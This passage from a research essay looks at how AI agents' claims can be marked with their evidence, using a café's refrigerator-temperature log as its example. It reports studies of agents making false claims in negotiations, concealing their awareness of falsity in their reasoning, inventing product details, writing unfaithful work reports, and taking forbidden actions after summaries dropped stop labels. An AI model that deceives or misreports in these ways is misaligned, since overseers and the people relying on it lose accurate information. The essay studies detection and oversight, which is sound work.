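Other experiments found even less benefit. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that negotiated over tasks for people who had confidential reasons for their preferences. With an added paragraph about honesty, 28 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it. The main difference was in their written reasoning, where 21 of the 30 agents without the paragraph acknowledged that the claim was false before sending it, compared with 12 of the 28 with it. The instruction may therefore have made false claims harder to detect without making them much rarer.

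*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested six versions of an honesty instruction on agents that sold goods in a simulated market, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist for verifying claims. Only a warning about a reputation penalty substantially reduced invented product details, and it did so for only two of the models. Those two still invented details 48% and 43% of the time under pressure to win sales.

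Both experiments gave the agents a reason to deceive, but a café's agent has little to gain from inventing a temperature. It may invent one without recognising that it has done so. GPT-5.1 behaved differently when told to guess about a missing image than when left to assume one was there, so a model may not treat its own assumption as a guess. An honest agent that finds yesterday's "4 °C" unmarked in the log can't tell that nobody measured it.

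### Marks generated from the tool log

Software can mark claims using the record of the agent's tool calls, so that the marks don't depend on the agent's own account. In Basu's NabaOS, the software that runs the tools creates a receipt for each call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, and key facts such as the number of results. The software signs it with a secret key the model never receives. If the model reports five emails and the receipt lists three, the software flags the claim.

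Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted responses, two-thirds of them with planted errors. The system caught 94% of invented tool calls, 88% of wrong counts, and 82% of inferences presented as facts, relying partly on the model's own labels for the inferences. It raised false alarms on 4% of clean responses. The overall detection rate of 91% is puzzling, because the rates for the six types of error average 87% and the test contained equal numbers of each type.

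Claims that the system marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, while those marked "Ungrounded", meaning they had no tool evidence, were correct 71.2% of the time. A reader who took "Ungrounded" to mean "false" would therefore usually be wrong. Most claims without evidence in a café's log would probably be true too.

Maxwell's *Epistemic Guard* goes further by preventing the software's normal interface from signing a model's own prose as evidence. It also distinguishes successful tool calls from those that failed, those the server rejected before running, and those during which the server crashed. In a test with 60 live replies, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims of completed actions but also flagged 13 of the 34 legitimate replies. If only 5% of a café agent's replies contained an unsupported claim, about one warning in nine would be correct, and the owner would probably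 start ignoring the warnings.

Matching a claim to a tool call is easier than deciding whether the output supports it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate checks. The paper's software rejected all 144 receipts with altered sources, quotations or event orders. But a simple rule that looked for shared words accepted all 16 claims written to resemble a source that did not support them. On a larger set of 384 pairs, a better rule accepted 7% of unsupported claims. A genuine message from Elin saying "All good this morning" would pass the first check, but the second would have to establish that it doesn't mention the refrigerator.

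A second model can do that kind of reading if it has the log and knows what to look for. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They then gave GPT-6 Astra the reports, the logs and a list of typical problems, such as a test that covered less than the report implied. It scored 93% on a measure that weights supported and unsupported reports equally (macro-F1), about 13 points higher than it scored with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

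That is a far better result than Advani's judges achieved, though the model was newer and only had to compare claims with records.

Another proposal, suggested by these results, is to let the log set the highest mark a claim can have and let a model lower that mark but never raise it. Without a thermometer reading, a temperature claim could not be marked "measured", however the agent worded it. If the only reading came from the freezer, the model could lower the mark for a claim about the refrigerator.

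### What a log and a signature can prove

A log still proves only what the tool returned. Maxwell says that *Epistemic Guard* offers no defence against a server that reports success while misreporting its internal state. A weather function that always returned 15 °C for Paris would get a valid receipt every time. Hu and colleagues likewise assume that the software recording the events is trustworthy. The owner therefore has to classify each tool before relying on marks from it, so that a refrigerator's temperature setting, for example, isn't counted as a measurement.

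PROV is a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for recording where data came from. It uses entities such as a photograph or a log entry, activities such as taking the photograph, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. The café could use it to record that the 08:40 entry came from a photograph Elin took. This makes histories easier to exchange between systems, but a valid PROV record can also describe an invented reading.

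A thermometer with its own secret key can sign each reading, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that device and was not altered on the way. The signature does not show that the thermometer was working or in the right place.

### Whether marks change what people believe

Even accurate marks are useless if readers ignore or misunderstand them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Its 210 participants viewed recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place. Most participants couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the model's message whether it had placed the right piece.

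| What participants received | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

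With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description of what the model had done helped considerably, even without a hedge. Adding accurate hedges helped further, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were wrong. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty led people to accept slightly fewer wrong moves than the description alone did, but also far fewer correct ones. On these moves, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying its errors.

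The participants judged recordings, and their judgments had no consequences for them. Still, the experiment supports writing down in detail what somebody observed, such as "display shows 5 °C, photograph at 08:40", before adding any expression of confidence.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that marks can also discourage checking. They gave 192 people medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People clicked on the linked sources for 32% of questions when each step of the reasoning had an uncertainty score, and for 56% when there were no scores. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. None of the formats made people's final answers significantly more accurate. The scores came from a model and may often have been overconfident, so people may have relied on them more than they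 should have.

General warnings seem to do little. In an experiment described in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot under a permanent banner. The more explicit banners lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had little effect on its influence over them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person experiment in which disclaimers and highlighted words made people less likely to accept wrong answers in some cases, but generally did not help them rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. A moderate expression of uncertainty can even increase trust, according to research cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

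Explanations carry a similar risk. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let them work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. A mark in a log should therefore point to Elin's message or photograph, not to the agent's explanation of why it believes her.

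None of these experiments tested marks that distinguish measured claims from assumed ones or involved records of physical work. But they give good reason to doubt that readers will respond well to a mark just because it is accurate.

Software could enforce the marks, so that the café relies less on readers noticing them. The form for the monthly temperature sheet could reject any figure with weaker evidence than a named person's report, which would prevent anyone from signing an assumed figure by accident. The owner would then have to leave a visible gap or find better evidence.

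### How the scheme could fail

An agent might mark every line "assumed" to avoid blame, but the mark would then be as uninformative as an "OK" on every line, and people would soon stop reading it. Generating marks from the log helps, because an agent then can't mark a thermometer reading as a guess without giving a reason. But if the café has no thermometer, nearly every temperature will be correctly marked "assumed", and the café would need to get a thermometer to change that.

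Most claims correctly marked as unverified will still be true. If "OK" is right on 98% of mornings, a reader who rejects every entry marked "assumed" will reject 49 true entries for every false one. The mark is more useful for deciding which entries to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that an interface that requires constant checking burdens its users, while one that only signals that evidence exists may falsely reassure them. The owner has to decide which few entries matter enough to check.

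Copying is probably a greater threat. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where one agent makes a doubtful decision and passes on only the result, which the next agent treats as settled. Passing an uncertainty signal along with the result reduced overconfidence in every model tested.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related loss. One model correctly identified a reason to stop, such as a missing approval, and a second model wrote a summary for a third, which had to choose an action. After several rounds of simulated summarising, 97% of the summaries no longer presented the problem as a reason to stop, though many still mentioned it. In a separate comparison, the third model chose a forbidden action 81% of the time. Restoring an explicit stop label reduced this to zero, while restoring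 only the description of the missing approval reduced it only to 73%.

These labels concerned permission to act, and evidence marks may behave differently. Still, the results suggest using a fixed label such as "ASSUMED", because a summary may drop a phrase like "we don't have a reading for this". Software should copy the label along with the value, without having a model rewrite it.

In an agent's records, a claim without a mark should count as "not known". Cognite's industrial data service instead treats a value without a status code as Good, according to its documentation, *Status codes*. This is convenient when most data comes from working sensors, but losing a mark can then make a value look more reliable.

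A mark can also stay in use after the checking behind it has become cursory. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of expert-checked, AI-written course materials, notes that students may go on trusting a "verified" label when this happens. It recommends recording who checked what, and when. For the café's thermometer, that means recording the date of the last test as well as the word "measured".

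Finally, staff can fake a photograph by resending last week's picture, photographing another refrigerator or asking an image generator for a display that reads 5 °C. A reassuring photograph is weaker evidence the more often staff would send one when the refrigerator is warm. If they send one on every safe morning and half of the unsafe ones, it only doubles the odds that the refrigerator is safe. If they send one on every safe morning but only one unsafe morning in 50, it multiplies the odds by 50.

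The agent could guard against old photographs by sending the worker a random number to place beside the display, although image software could add the number to an old photograph. C2PA, a standard for signed information about the origin of images and other media, could help show that a particular camera took the picture, but the camera might have been pointed at a screen. A networked thermometer is usually a simpler way to check the temperature of a café's refrigerator.

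### Measuring whether the marks are right

An organisation that adopts such a scheme should measure the marks separately from the claims. The following measures are proposals for records of physical work, though Basu and Poelitz and colleagues have used versions of the third and the fifth in other settings:

- **Overrating:** how many claims have a stronger mark than the evidence in the log supports. A person would grade a random sample without seeing the original marks.
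- **Underrating:** how many claims have a weaker mark than the evidence supports. An agent that marks everything "assumed" would do well on overrating and badly here.
- **Truth at each mark:** how often claims with each mark turn out to be true when somebody checks the refrigerator.
- **Survival:** how many marks are still attached and unchanged after an agent has summarised or transferred the record. If 95% survive each transfer, only 77% survive five.
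- **Effect on readers:** how many true and false entries people accept with the marks and without them.

Overrating is probably the most important error for certification, because someone may vouch for a fact without the evidence its mark implies. It is also easier to measure than truth, since the grader needs only the log, while checking whether a claim is true requires someone to inspect the refrigerator. If a grader finds no overrated claims in a random sample of 100, the true rate of overrating could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.
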